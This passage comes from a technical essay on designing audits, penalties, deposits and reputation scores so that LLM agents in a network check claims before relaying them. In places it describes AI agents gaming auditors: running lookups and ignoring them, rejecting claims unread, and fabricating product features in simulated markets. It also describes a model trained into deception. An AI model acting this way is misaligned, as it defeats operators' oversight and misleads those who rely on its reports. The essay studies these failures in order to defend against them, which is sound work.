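The same thing happens when audits are imperfect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a general version, where an inspection catches a violator only with some probability, and again finds a single equilibrium in which both sides randomize. With the worked example's error rates, the auditor's rate becomes 1/(0.85*F*) and the share of unchecked claims *K*/(0.9*G*). If an audit costs a fifth of what catching a fault is worth, agents skip 22% of checks. Doubling the penalty from 11.8 reduces the share of claims the auditor inspects from 10% to 5%, but agents still skip 22%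 of checks. Ignoring interception, *R* is 0.45 at both penalties, so false claims die out. If an audit instead cost more than about 57% of the value of catching a fault, agents would skip more than 63% of checks. *R* would then be above 1, and increasing the penalty would not reduce it.

Later work has challenged Tsebelis's result. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) split the payoffs into finer parts, rebuilt the game from empirical findings and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari kept the original payoffs but changed how people choose. In their simulations, finite groups of citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better, and chance eventually leads to a state where everyone offends or nobody does. The crime-free state was more likely when the penalty was either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when the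 penalty was intermediate.

When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again made no difference, and the outcome depended on whether crime began above or below *K*/*G*. Crime that began below this level took over, because inspectors at first found too little of it to justify inspecting.

These results depend on individuals changing their behavior only by imitating others, so crime can never return once nobody offends. A language model can start skipping checks without seeing another agent do so, so it is less plausible that misconduct would disappear permanently from a network of AI agents. The warning about scarce auditors applies more readily, since an auditor that relaxes while misconduct is rare may let it spread.

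### Publishing the rate

A better remedy is to commit the auditor to an audit probability in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) discusses a version of the inspection game, first studied by Maschler, in which the inspector announces a binding inspection probability and the other side then picks its best response. If the inspector commits to the same rate it would have used in the equilibrium without commitment, the other side complies fully and the inspector ends up better off. Violations no longer have to occur to give the inspector a reason to inspect.

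In the worked example, an operator who commits to auditing 10% of claims with a penalty of 12 can expect every agent to check. The penalty matters again because the auditor no longer responds to a larger one by auditing less. The operator can also make Becker's trade by publishing a lower audit rate with a higher penalty.

Keeping the promise to audit is difficult. Once every agent checks, audits turn up only false alarms and the few claims whose faults a check missed, so each audit looks like a waste of money. If agents suspect that the auditor has stopped, they are back in the inspection game. Paying the auditor by the number of faults it finds also puts them back in that game.

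A published rate is credible only if others can verify it, which standard cryptography allows. Before each period, the auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of a secret random number. The number and each claim's identifier together determine whether the auditor must inspect that claim. At the end of the period, the auditor reveals the number, and anyone can recompute the list and compare it with the audit reports. Agents can't predict which claims will be on the list, and the auditor can't shorten it without being noticed. The method proves which claims were due for audit, but not that the auditor inspected them carefully.

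### Planning for the worst equilibrium

Committing to an audit probability doesn't determine what agents do when two actions give them the same payoff. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model a principal, such as a benefits agency, that pays applicants according to the category they report. Applicants know their true category but may report another. The principal commits in advance to an audit probability for each category. An audit always detects a false report, which then incurs a penalty at least as large as the payment. When several patterns of reporting are equilibria, meaning that no applicant would gain by changing only their own report, the model assumes that applicants settle on the one that is worst for the principal. This assumption suits networks of AI agents because many copies of one model may break ties in the same way.

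In a two-category example, half the applicants belong to a low category paid 1 and half to a high category paid 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. A low-category applicant gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* by lying, where *p* is the audit probability for the high category. These are equal at *p* = 1/4. Just above that rate, everyone is honest and the principal's payoff per applicant is close to 1.875. At exactly 1/4, the low-category applicants may all lie, which would reduce the payoff to 0.25. No rate is exactly optimal, because the payoff improves as *p* falls toward 1/4 but can drop sharply when *p* reaches it.

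An operator should therefore never set the penalty exactly at the deterrence condition. The margin must be wider to cover uncertainty about the auditor's accuracy than to break ties. If the true detection rate were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the penalty needed at a 10% audit probability would rise from 11.8 to 13.3.

Das and colleagues prove that applicants tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds the best available return from lying, and otherwise report whichever category makes lying most profitable. An algorithm can therefore find nearly optimal audit probabilities by searching a number of candidates that grows with the square of the number of categories. A second algorithm handles an unknown mix of applicants that changes from round to round, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks toward zero.

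Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lowest category, so auditing it is useless. If agents label the claims they relay as "checked" or "unchecked", and "checked" earns more trust or pay, audits meant to catch unverified relaying should go to the claims labelled "checked".

A larger penalty never hurts the principal, because the principal can lower the audit probability in proportion and get the same behaviour with fewer audits. This is Becker's trade-off between penalties and audits, now proved for an auditor who commits to its audit policy. The principal also gains nothing by adjusting its rates after seeing the reports, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. That favours a fixed published rate, which is simpler to verify.

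When an auditor has a fixed budget, there is a minimum number of audits below which everyone reporting the highest category is an equilibrium, however the auditor distributes its effort. In the two-category example, that minimum is one audit for every four applicants. In the worked example, with a penalty of 11.8, it is 10 audits per 100 relayed claims. If traffic doubled and audit capacity stayed the same, the audit probability would fall to 5% and skipping would become worthwhile for every agent at once. An operator with limited audit capacity should either size that capacity for peak traffic or raise the penalty in advance.

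The model assumes perfect audits, and Das and colleagues leave noisy ones for future work. In some of their simulations, most applicants belong to the top category, and the best policy lets everyone claim it because enforcing honesty would do more harm than the few false reports.

### How much to check in each audit

An auditor can put its effort into auditing more often or checking more in each audit. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* varies both. One GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposes a trade, and another, the Risk Manager, approves or rejects it. With each proposal, the Trader can submit up to four fixed-format claims about intent, risk, exposure to price changes and confidence. The Risk Manager audits with probability *q*, the audit intensity, and checks *B* of the four claims, chosen at random.

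In theory, *q* and *B* can substitute for each other. If exactly one of the four claims is false, checking one claim in 40% of proposals catches it as often as checking all four in 10%, for the same total effort. If two claims are false, checking one claim in 40% of proposals catches the Trader 20% of the time, compared with 10% for checking all four in 10%. Frequent light audits are at least as good as rare full ones, unless each audit takes a lot of effort however few claims it checks, or a fault is visible only when the auditor compares several claims.

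The paper's deterrence condition is similar to Ertemel's. If the Trader gains *V* from an approved bad trade and loses *L* when caught, and honest and false reports cost the same to write, the chance of detection must be at least *V*/(*V* + *L*). The researchers ran 200 proposals with each of five random seeds. The table gives their results for three levels of temptation at *q* = 0.3, where the chance of detection can't exceed 30%.

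| Gain *V* and loss *L* | Detection needed to deter | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

The paper attributes the low rates to deterrence. However, in the first two rows the audits were too rare to deter a Trader that maximized its gain, and bad approvals were still below half a percent. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% without any audits when *V* was 1 and *L* was 2. More likely, the model was mostly honest to begin with, or the Risk Manager's rule of rejecting doubtful proposals screened out the bad ones. The paper does say that deception increased without audits when temptation was high, but the figures it reports for high temptation are all at *q* = 0.3.

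The results for *B* have a similar problem. Bad approvals were 0.6% when the Risk Manager checked one claim per audit, 1.2% with two and 1.0% with all four, which the paper takes as evidence that minimal spot checks are enough. But no single-claim audits found a fault, compared with 22% of two-claim audits and 26% of four-claim audits. If faults lay in individual claims, checking one of the four at random should have found a fault at least a quarter as often as checking all four. The zero suggests that single-claim audits couldn't detect the faults, perhaps because the faults were inconsistencies between claims. If audits never detect faults, no penalty can satisfy the deterrence condition.

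The experiment gives much better support for making claims checkable than for auditing them more often. Among compliant trades within 8% of the limits, the Risk Manager approved at most about 9% when the Trader submitted no claims and over 96% when it did. More auditing didn't add to this benefit, and the two agents' combined payoff fell slightly, from 1.64 with no audits to 1.54 when the Risk Manager audited every proposal.

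### What penalty does a 1–5% audit rate presuppose?

Proposals for real agent networks tend to assume low audit rates. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, describe DOVIS, a protocol for ranking agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. Agents that call other agents regularly send summaries of the results to a central index. To guard against inflated successes and hidden failures, the index audits about 1–5% of the records at random in each reporting period. Each record covers one caller, one agent called and one type of task. An agent that fails an audit loses weight in the rankings, loses visibility or, at worst, is suspended from the marketplace. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that the prospect of these penalties makes systematic cheating unattractive even when audits are rare.

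Whether it does depends on the size of the penalty. With the worked example's error rates, an agent must lose at least 118 times what it gains from a false record at a 1% audit rate, and 24 times at 5%. If the agent gains 1 from the false record and keeps 0.5 per claim, a suspension would have to deprive it of the earnings from about 235 claims at 1%, or 47 at 5%. One record can also summarize many calls, so the gain from falsifying it may be far larger than the saving from one skipped check.

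Another weakness of suspension is that the operator can suspend an agent only once, however many false records the audits find. Suppose an agent falsifies all 20 records it files in a period. At a 5% audit rate, the audits have about a 60% chance of catching it at least once, compared with about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm against an honest agent. To deter the agent, the loss from suspension must then be about 36 times the gain from one false record, compared with 24 times if it falsified only one.

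An established agent with steady work might well lose that much from a suspension or a drop in the rankings, but an agent that has little traffic or plans to leave soon would not. For those agents, the operator has to either combine a 1–5% audit rate with a deposit or audit more often.

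## Deciding what to penalise, whom, and by what means

The deterrence condition gives the size of a penalty for relaying claims without verifying them. With the worked example's numbers, penalising agents for relaying false claims instead would drive careful agents out of the network, even though it may seem fairer because it targets the claims that do the damage.

### Penalizing the missing check or the false claim

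If auditors inspect 10% of relayed claims, the penalty for unverified relaying must be at least 1/(0.1 × 0.85), or 11.8. At that penalty, a careful agent loses about 0.06 per claim to false alarms.

Under a penalty for false relaying, auditors check whether the claim is true. If 10 of 100 incoming claims are false, an agent that never checks relays all 100. Auditors who inspected every one would flag 9 of the 10 false claims and 4.5 of the 90 true ones, a total of 13.5. An agent that always checks relays the 90 true claims and the 1 false claim that its check missed, and would receive 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 flags. Checking therefore prevents only 8.1 flags per 100 claims. The penalty has to be at least 1/(0.1 × 0.081), or about 123, and the agent that always checks loses 0.1 × 0.054 × 123, or about 0.67 per claim.

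| At a 10% audit probability | Penalty for unverified relaying | Penalty for false relaying |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 100 claims if all were audited, agent never checks | 90 | 13.5 |
| Flags per 100 claims if all were audited, agent always checks | 5 | 5.4 |
| Smallest penalty that deters | 11.8 | 123 |
| Careful agent's loss per claim | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| What it keeps of its 1.5 after paying for the check | 0.44 | −0.17 |

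At a penalty of 123, an agent that never checks also ends up 0.17 below zero, so both kinds of agent would do better to stop handling claims. Auditing more often with a smaller penalty doesn't help, because the careful agent's loss depends only on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty. A more accurate auditor reduces that loss, since five sixths of it comes from false alarms about true claims, and the careful agent breaks even once the false-alarm rate falls to about 3.5%. A penalty for relaying false claims is therefore best kept for claims that an auditor can verify almost with certainty, such as whether an order exists in the shop's database.

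The penalty for false relaying also has to grow as false claims become rarer. If 1% of incoming claims were false instead of 10%, the penalty would have to be about 1,230, so successful containment would weaken the incentive that produced it. The penalty needed for unverified relaying stays at 11.8 however many claims are false.

### What counts as evidence of a check

Penalising an agent for skipping a check only works if auditors can tell whether it made the check. An agent's statement that it verified a claim is poor evidence, because a language model can write "verified" without having checked anything. Records kept by software the agent cannot edit are better evidence. For example, a database log can show that the agent looked up order 81 before relaying the claim about it.

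An agent can leave a genuine record of running a lookup and still ignore the result. Reid and colleagues describe how human reviewers who face too many approval requests start approving by reflex, and they recommend adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The same test works on agents. An agent that ignores its lookups would miss three planted false claims in a row. In the worked example, a real check misses a planted claim 10% of the time, so an agent that really checks would miss all three only once in a thousand attempts.

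The rule also has to cover rejected claims. The network in the worked example pays 1.5 for a rejection too, so an agent could reject everything unread, collect full pay and never relay anything an auditor could penalise. Requiring agents to provide the same evidence of a check for each rejection prevents this.

### Why a fixed rule may not be enough

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm however careful it was, and negligence, which makes it pay only if it took less care than a standard requires. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan, 2022), a University of Alberta thesis, applies both to a regulator that wants a social media platform to limit disinformation. In theory, a strict-liability fine equal to the harm would induce the right amount of effort. Khan considers this impractical because a regulator can rarely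 trace a riot or a health scare to one platform. The regulator could instead audit the platform's effort against a standard, but the thesis's abstract reports that no penalty based on a static rule, however large, can induce adequate effort.

A platform never exceeds the standard, whatever the fine. The proof starts from the platform's costs, which are the cost of its effort plus an expected fine, calculated as the probability of an audit times the chance of failing it times the size of the fine. A platform that meets the standard never fails an audit, so any further effort would raise its costs without reducing the expected fine.

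This result is weaker than the abstract suggests. Khan acknowledges in the body of the thesis that a static rule works if the standard demands exactly the socially optimal effort and every platform complies. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the further assumption that people who write disinformation learn to get around any fixed standard while the regulator lacks the data to keep it up to date.

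The assumption is plausible for networks of agents. Suppose agents are required to check that a claim cites a source, and liars learn to plant sources. Every agent would still make the check and auditors would find no fault, but the share of false claims that the check catches might fall from 90% to 30%. *R* would then rise from 0.15 to 1.05, and false claims would spread through the network even though every agent complied.

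Khan also models a standard that weakens gradually while nothing goes wrong and tightens sharply after a harmful event. A platform that looks ahead then makes more effort than the current standard requires, because an incident would bring a long period of strict, costly requirements. Its effort reaches the social optimum only if the regulator demands more than the optimum after an incident. Even a regulator that could predict harm perfectly couldn't always choose the right standard without knowing what the effort costs the platform.

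The model has a single platform, whose effort determines how likely an incident is. In a network of 100 agents, extra checking by one agent barely changes that likelihood, so the threat of stricter rules for everyone would give each agent little reason to check more. An operator could instead tighten the requirements only for agents that relayed the false claim. Updating the required check regularly is simpler, and the operator could plant claims that imitate the latest false ones to find out when an update is due.

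### Dividing blame between the originator and the relaying agents

Suppose agent A invents a claim, B and C relay it unchecked, and D acts on it. Research on *failure attribution*, the task of finding which agent and which step made a multi-agent run fail, offers several ways to assign blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have saved the run. Several steps can pass this test, and the paper picks the earliest, which here is A's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure became inevitable. If C was supposed to catch such errors, they would blame C, because the run could still have recovered until C missed this one. *ASCon* (2026) lets several agents share responsibility, each for its own faulty steps.

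Naming one culprit helps a developer find what to repair, but it is a poor basis for penalties. If only A is penalised, B and C have no reason to check. If B and C split a penalty of 12, each faces 6, and at a 10% audit probability the expected loss from skipping a check is 0.51, which is less than the cost of checking. Each relaying agent should therefore face the full penalty for its own missing check, however many others did the same. The auditor then only has to establish whether that agent checked the claim, without reconstructing the cascade.

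The originator needs a separate rule, because it had no incoming claim to check. A workable rule penalises an agent for asserting something that its own records contradict or don't support. This spares an agent that relied in good faith on a bad document. The penalty has to scale with what the originator gains, which may be much more than the saving from a skipped check. At a 10% audit probability, a lie that earns the agent 5 requires a penalty of about 59.

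Rules that require auditors to work out afterwards which component caused a failure are also unreliable in practice. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and step. The experts' first independent labels agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement). Given complete logs and the correct answer to the task, the best automated method that worked from the logs alone named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. With the answer but without the inputs each agent had received, they were about 56% and 19%. Penalties based on the best of these results would fall on the wrong component about a third of the time. Newer models may do better than those tested,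 which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles the operator assigns in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor. They add that when a cascade crosses between companies, the companies need shared agent identities and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would sign its own entries, so that it couldn't deny having made them if an audit later contradicted them.

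### How a penalty reaches a software agent

An agent has no bank account by default, so a penalty has to take something that the agent's software or its owner controls. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time or model credits, and payments held in escrow until someone has verified the work, though it leaves the details for later. Escrow is convenient when agents earn steadily. In the worked example, holding the pay for eight claims in escrow is enough to cover a penalty of 12.

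Making agents forfeit a *deposit* when an auditor flags them can also remove careless ones. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a scheme for training groups of agents, permanently excludes an agent once its balance falls below a minimum. If an agent gains at most *b* when it isn't flagged and loses *s* when it is, its balance shrinks on average whenever the chance of a flag exceeds *b*/(*s* + *b*). With a deposit of 20 and earnings of 1.5 per claim, that threshold is 7%. At a 10% audit probability, an agent that never checks has a 9% chance of a flag on each claim and will eventually run out of money, while a careful agent's chance is about 0.5%.

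Larger deposits don't always deter better. An honest agent pays the cost of keeping money locked up every period, whereas a cheat loses the deposit once. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that raising the deposit strengthens deterrence only if the cost of locking up each unit per period is below 1 − *β*, where *β* is the value today of one unit received next period. If *β* is 0.99, the limit is 1% per period. Above that limit, a larger deposit makes cheating more attractive, so the operator should let deposits earn interest or keep them small.

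Deposits also shut out agents with little money. *AgentCity* (2026) lets several agents pool their deposits for a task. The agent at fault bears most of any loss, and the others share the rest. Sharing losses gives members a reason to be careful about whom they admit, but a careless pool manager can expose all of them to losses.

Penalties that depend on an agent's reputation can drive out honest newcomers, because honest agents also make mistakes. In *TRUST* (2025), people stake money on their votes about whether a model's reasoning is sound, and a wrong vote is more likely to lose them their stake if their reputation is low. Suppose an honest voter is wrong 10% of the time, earns 1 for a correct vote and risks losing 10 for a wrong one. If the chance of losing the stake after a wrong vote ranges from 10% at the highest reputation to 100% at the lowest, the voter gains an average of 0.8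 per vote at the highest reputation but loses an average of 0.1 at the lowest, so honest newcomers who start there would do better to leave.

Lost work and suspension are penalties that need no deposit. An agent can lose work gradually as its reputation falls, while suspension stops its work at once. Reid and colleagues identify *graduated sanctions*, which start small and grow with repeated offences, as one of the conditions under which communities have preserved shared resources such as fisheries. An agent could similarly forfeit pay for a first fault and be suspended only after several.

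A penalty can also be a *training signal*. The developer scores relaying a claim without checking it as a failure, and adjusts the model's weights to make this less frequent. This changes the model directly, but it may teach the model to satisfy the auditor without really checking claims, for example by running lookups and ignoring the results. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the scores from safety monitors out of any training signal. A developer who trains on audit findings anyway should at least judge the model by a separate set of audits that are never used in training.

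Finally, a contract that states who pays for which faults can place the penalty on the company or person who runs the agent. That owner can change the agent's instructions, replace its model or withdraw it. Penalising the owner fails if nobody can connect the agent to them. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen when several agents share login credentials, or when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it was doing.

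### When nobody can establish the truth

All these penalties assume that an auditor can tell whether an agent checked a claim or whether the claim was true. Sometimes an auditor can tell neither. *Peer prediction* methods instead score an agent's answer by how well it helps predict other agents' answers. They assume that agents that have actually examined the same thing will give related answers, even if no one knows which answers are right.

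Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one such method to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant T's answer, first without seeing participant S's answer and then after seeing it. S's score is

log Pr(T's answer | S's answer) − log Pr(T's answer)

S's score is positive if S's answer made T's answer easier to predict. If it raises the probability of T's answer from 0.4 to 0.6, S scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages the results. It also scores the experts in a way that rewards them for reporting honest probabilities.

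In the worked example, this could cover the cost of a check. Suppose two agents independently receive the same claim, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the expert knows how accurate checks are. If both agents check and report honestly, each scores 0.22 on average. An agent that reports "true" without checking scores −0.12 on average if its partner checks and reports honestly. Paying agents three times their score would make a check worth slightly more than it costs, and no auditor would need to learn whether the claim was true.

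Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. In one other equilibrium, every agent always reports "true", all of them score zero, and none gains by being the only one to check. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium given enough participants and experts, but this guarantee requires many of both. With four possible answers and moderate assumptions about how far beliefs vary, their formula gives roughly 1,500 of each.

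Peer prediction worked with far fewer models in the experiments. Retraining on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when earlier training made it deceptive, even though the expert was an untuned model with only 0.135 billion parameters. A language model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened.

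The main weakness of peer prediction for containing cascades is that it would reward agents for repeating a claim they copied from the same source, because their answers predict each other well. An operator therefore has to collect the answers before the agents hear from one another, preferably from different models with different evidence. Chen, Zhu and Han (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, build their evaluating agents on distinct base models and also score them without knowing the correct answers. Both methods need at least two independent checks of each claim, which gives up part of the saving from dividing the work.

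Complaints are a cheaper source of information. In the simulated market of Yang and colleagues, the platform never learns which product attributes are real and sees only how often buyers complain. Misled buyers don't always complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A merchant's reputation *r*, between 0 and 1, recovers a little each round and falls by

penalty = *b* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075)

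where *D* is the complaint rate and *b* is a strength that the platform chooses. The last factor forgives complaint rates up to 7.5%, a margin above the 5% that honest merchants receive by mistake. The middle factor makes the same excess of complaints cost a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation, to offset the lighter scrutiny of trusted sellers.

The platform can estimate the forgiven level from the lowest complaint rates in the market, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. The 3.6 comes from an assumed relation between reputation and complaints, since the platform never sees who was misled and so can't estimate that number from complaints.

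Yang and colleagues compared this penalty with five alternatives and no penalty, using four LLMs in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. With all four LLMs, it gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants. Honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty, 96% under three established reputation rules and 89% when the researchers removed the forgiven band. The 100% figure mostly follows from the design, because the band sits above the simulated rate of mistaken complaints. In a real market that rate would vary, and some honest merchants would exceed the band.

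The method depends on victims noticing that they were misled. It fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, and LLM buyers may be poor at noticing. The four models chose a listing padded with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time. In a network of agents, complaints would also arrive too late to intercept a false claim.

### Can a penalty deter an agent that doesn't remember?

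Many agents start each task with a blank context, and their weights don't change between tasks. If an agent carries nothing over from a penalty to its next decision, penalties may seem unable to deter it. Reid and colleagues observe that an AI "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions".

An agent can respond to a penalty it has never suffered if it reads about the penalty before acting, but the evidence that reading is enough is weak. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of an instruction to be honest, and only a warning that described the reputation penalty reduced fabrication substantially. When the models were under pressure to win sales, this warning brought fabrication down to 48% in GPT-4.1-mini and 43% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left it at 72% in Llama 3.3 and 81% in Gemma 3. In a separate test, reminding merchants every round that fabrication would damage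 their reputation and then reduce their sales left fabrication near 50%.

Memory can also be stored in the software around the model. Yang and colleagues' software inserted a note after each loss of reputation. When the note later disappeared, merchants went back to fabricating once their ratings recovered. Fabrication held steady at 20% in Llama and 16% in Gemma when the software kept the note in view.

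It is less clear that the merchants were responding to the loss itself. As a control, the researchers inserted a neutral note of the same length at the same moments, and it changed almost nothing, with or without the penalty. They conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, but they also report that when the real note appeared every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore matter more than the penalty, which perhaps mainly determined when the note appeared. An operator should try the note without a penalty first, since it costs almost nothing.

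Penalties can work even if the agent doesn't learn from them, as long as its owner does. A company that keeps forfeiting deposits has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to a model that checks claims. Penalties can also work through selection, because if careless agents run out of money and careful ones don't, the share of careful agents rises even if no individual agent changes.

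The objection does hold for an agent that has no deposit, keeps no notes and has no owner the operator can trace. Penalties can't affect it, so the operator has to refuse its claims or rely on interception, which takes far more audits.

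## Setting how reputation is earned, lost and forgotten

A network can penalise any agent that has steady work by giving it less, whether or not the agent has posted a deposit. How much work the agent loses, and for how long, depends on how far one audit result moves its reputation score and how quickly that effect fades.

### Three rules for updating a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for online commerce that estimates how likely an agent is to behave well next time. With *g* good results and *n* bad ones on record, the score is

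*r* = (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *n* + 2)

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven good results and one bad one scores 0.8. The added constants keep short records from producing extreme scores, so a single good result gives 0.67 instead of 1. The operator multiplies both counts by *λ* before adding each new result, which makes old results fade and removes the need to store the full history.

An *exponential moving average* moves the score part of the way toward the latest result:

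*r* ← *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*x*

Here *x* is 1 for a passed audit and 0 for a fault. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses this rule for LLM agents, with *x* as a graded performance score between 0 and 1.

*Per-period decay* multiplies the score by *λ* once per period (*r* ← *λr*), even if nothing has happened. In a simple version, the operator then adds a point for a pass or subtracts one for a fault.

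Suppose an agent passes one audit in each of four periods, commits a fault in the fifth, passes in the sixth and then has no audits for two periods. The table shows its score at *λ* = 0.85, starting from 0.5 under the first two rules and from 0 points under per-period decay.

| After | Beta reputation | Moving average | Per-period decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 3.19 points |
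| The fault | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.71 points |
| One more pass | 0.70 | 0.68 | 2.45 points |
| Two periods without an audit | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.77 points |

The rules differ most when the agent is idle. The beta score and the moving average stay the same until the next result, while per-period decay removes 28% of the points. The operator can change this behaviour. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) notes that the original beta system discounts old results each time a new one arrives, while a later version discounts them each period. Under the later version, the beta score in the example would fall from 0.70 to 0.68.

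Forgetting also caps beta scores. After a long unbroken run of passes, *g* settles at 1/(1 − *λ*), which is 20 at *λ* = 0.95 and 6.7 at *λ* = 0.85. The highest possible scores are then 0.95 and 0.88. At *λ* = 0.85, an operator who reserved a task for agents scoring above 0.9 would exclude every agent. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which applies the beta system to LLM negotiators, reports that trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12. Those are the limits at *λ* = 0.9 if each episode adds one unit of evidence.

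All three rules can mislead if good conduct is more likely to be recorded than bad conduct. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender building trust with a receiver. An honest report of one kind raises the sender's score, a detected lie lowers it, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If the receiver detects 10% of the lies, the score settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, even though half the reports of that kind are lies. An operator can avoid most of this bias by updating scores only from randomly audited claims and counting both passes and faults. At the audit accuracy in the worked example, an agent that checked half its claims would then pass about 53% of its audits.

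### Half-lives

The *half-life* of a result is the time it takes to lose half its weight:

half-life = ln 2/(−ln *λ*)

A score's half-life is 13.5 periods at *λ* = 0.95 and 4.3 at *λ* = 0.85. Most operators will find it easier to choose a half-life and convert it with *λ* = 2^(−1/half-life). A half-life of 30 periods requires *λ* = 0.977. The length of a period matters as much as *λ*. If a period is one hour, a score at *λ* = 0.95 keeps about 2.5% of its value after three days.

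If a reputation score decays with each audit result, its half-life is measured in audits. At a 10% audit probability, an agent that relays 20 claims per period is audited twice per period on average, so a half-life of 13.5 audits lasts about 7 periods. For an agent that relays one claim per period, it lasts about 135 periods. Past faults therefore fade faster for busy agents, and an operator who wants a fault to count for the same length of time for every agent should make scores decay by period instead.

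### Why old results should fade

The plain beta model assumes that each agent has a fixed probability of behaving well (ElSalamouny, 2009). An AI agent's behavior can change suddenly when its owner replaces the model or edits its instructions, so earlier results may be poor evidence of how it behaves now.

Jøsang and Ismail illustrate forgetting with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score returns to neutral only after the last bad rating. By their formula, the score falls below neutral after 11 bad ratings at *λ* = 0.95 and after 5 at *λ* = 0.85. If the operator knows when an agent's model changed, it is better to shrink that agent's record at once, without eroding everyone else's.

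Fading also keeps old reputations from conferring permanent authority. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives agents with better reputations more voting weight and more access, so it shrinks both of an agent's beta counts the longer the agent has been inactive. Finally, fading lets agents recover from a mistake or a false alarm. If a single fault permanently lowered an agent's reputation, the agent would have less to lose from the next one.

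When audits are rare, an agent's reputation score falls slowly even if old results are discounted quickly. Under the moving average at *λ* = 0.85, an agent with a near-perfect score that stops checking claims needs five recorded faults to fall below 0.5. At a 10% audit probability, five audits take about 50 relayed claims. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore combine each agent's history with an assessment of its current answer, which can reduce its influence immediately. They tested the method on groups of LLM agents that debate a question and vote. On competition mathematics problems, with some agents attacking, it reached 62% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best alternative. The method also limited the influence of agents built on the same model, so the gain isn't due to the current-answer assessment alone.

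### What forgetting costs in deterrence

A fault that fades quickly costs the agent less. Suppose a fault initially costs an agent 1 per period, for example because others send it two fewer claims, each of which would have left it 0.5 after paying for a check. The loss shrinks by the factor *λ* each period, and the agent values a unit next period at 0.99 of a unit now. The total loss is worth

1 + 0.99*λ* + (0.99*λ*)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99*λ*)

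This total replaces the penalty *F* in the deterrence condition, so the audit probability must be at least 1/(0.85 × total).

| Decay factor | Half-life in periods | Value of the loss | Audit probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | none | 100 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 7% |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 19% |

At a 10% audit probability, *λ* must be at least 0.924, which corresponds to a half-life of about 9 periods. An operator who prefers a *λ* of 0.85 can keep the audit probability at 10% by requiring a deposit and deducting about 5.5 from it for each fault.

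Slow decay is much less useful against an agent that plans to leave. If the agent will leave in ten periods, the loss is worth 7.7 at *λ* = 0.95, which requires an audit probability of 15%, and 5.2 at *λ* = 0.85, which requires 23%.

These figures assume that every fault starts with the same loss, as in a system that subtracts a fixed number of points. Under the moving average, a lower *λ* makes the initial loss larger. A fault lowers a perfect score by 0.05 at *λ* = 0.95 and by 0.15 at *λ* = 0.85. If the score updates once per period and earnings are proportional to it, the loss is worth 0.84 of a period's full earnings at *λ* = 0.95 and 0.95 at *λ* = 0.85, so faster forgetting deters slightly better. Under the beta rule, the values for an agent with a long clean record are 0.76 and 0.73. The increase from 7% to 19% is therefore a drawback of fast decay in a points system, and operators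 using another rule would need to repeat the calculation.

### Lost records and records that wait

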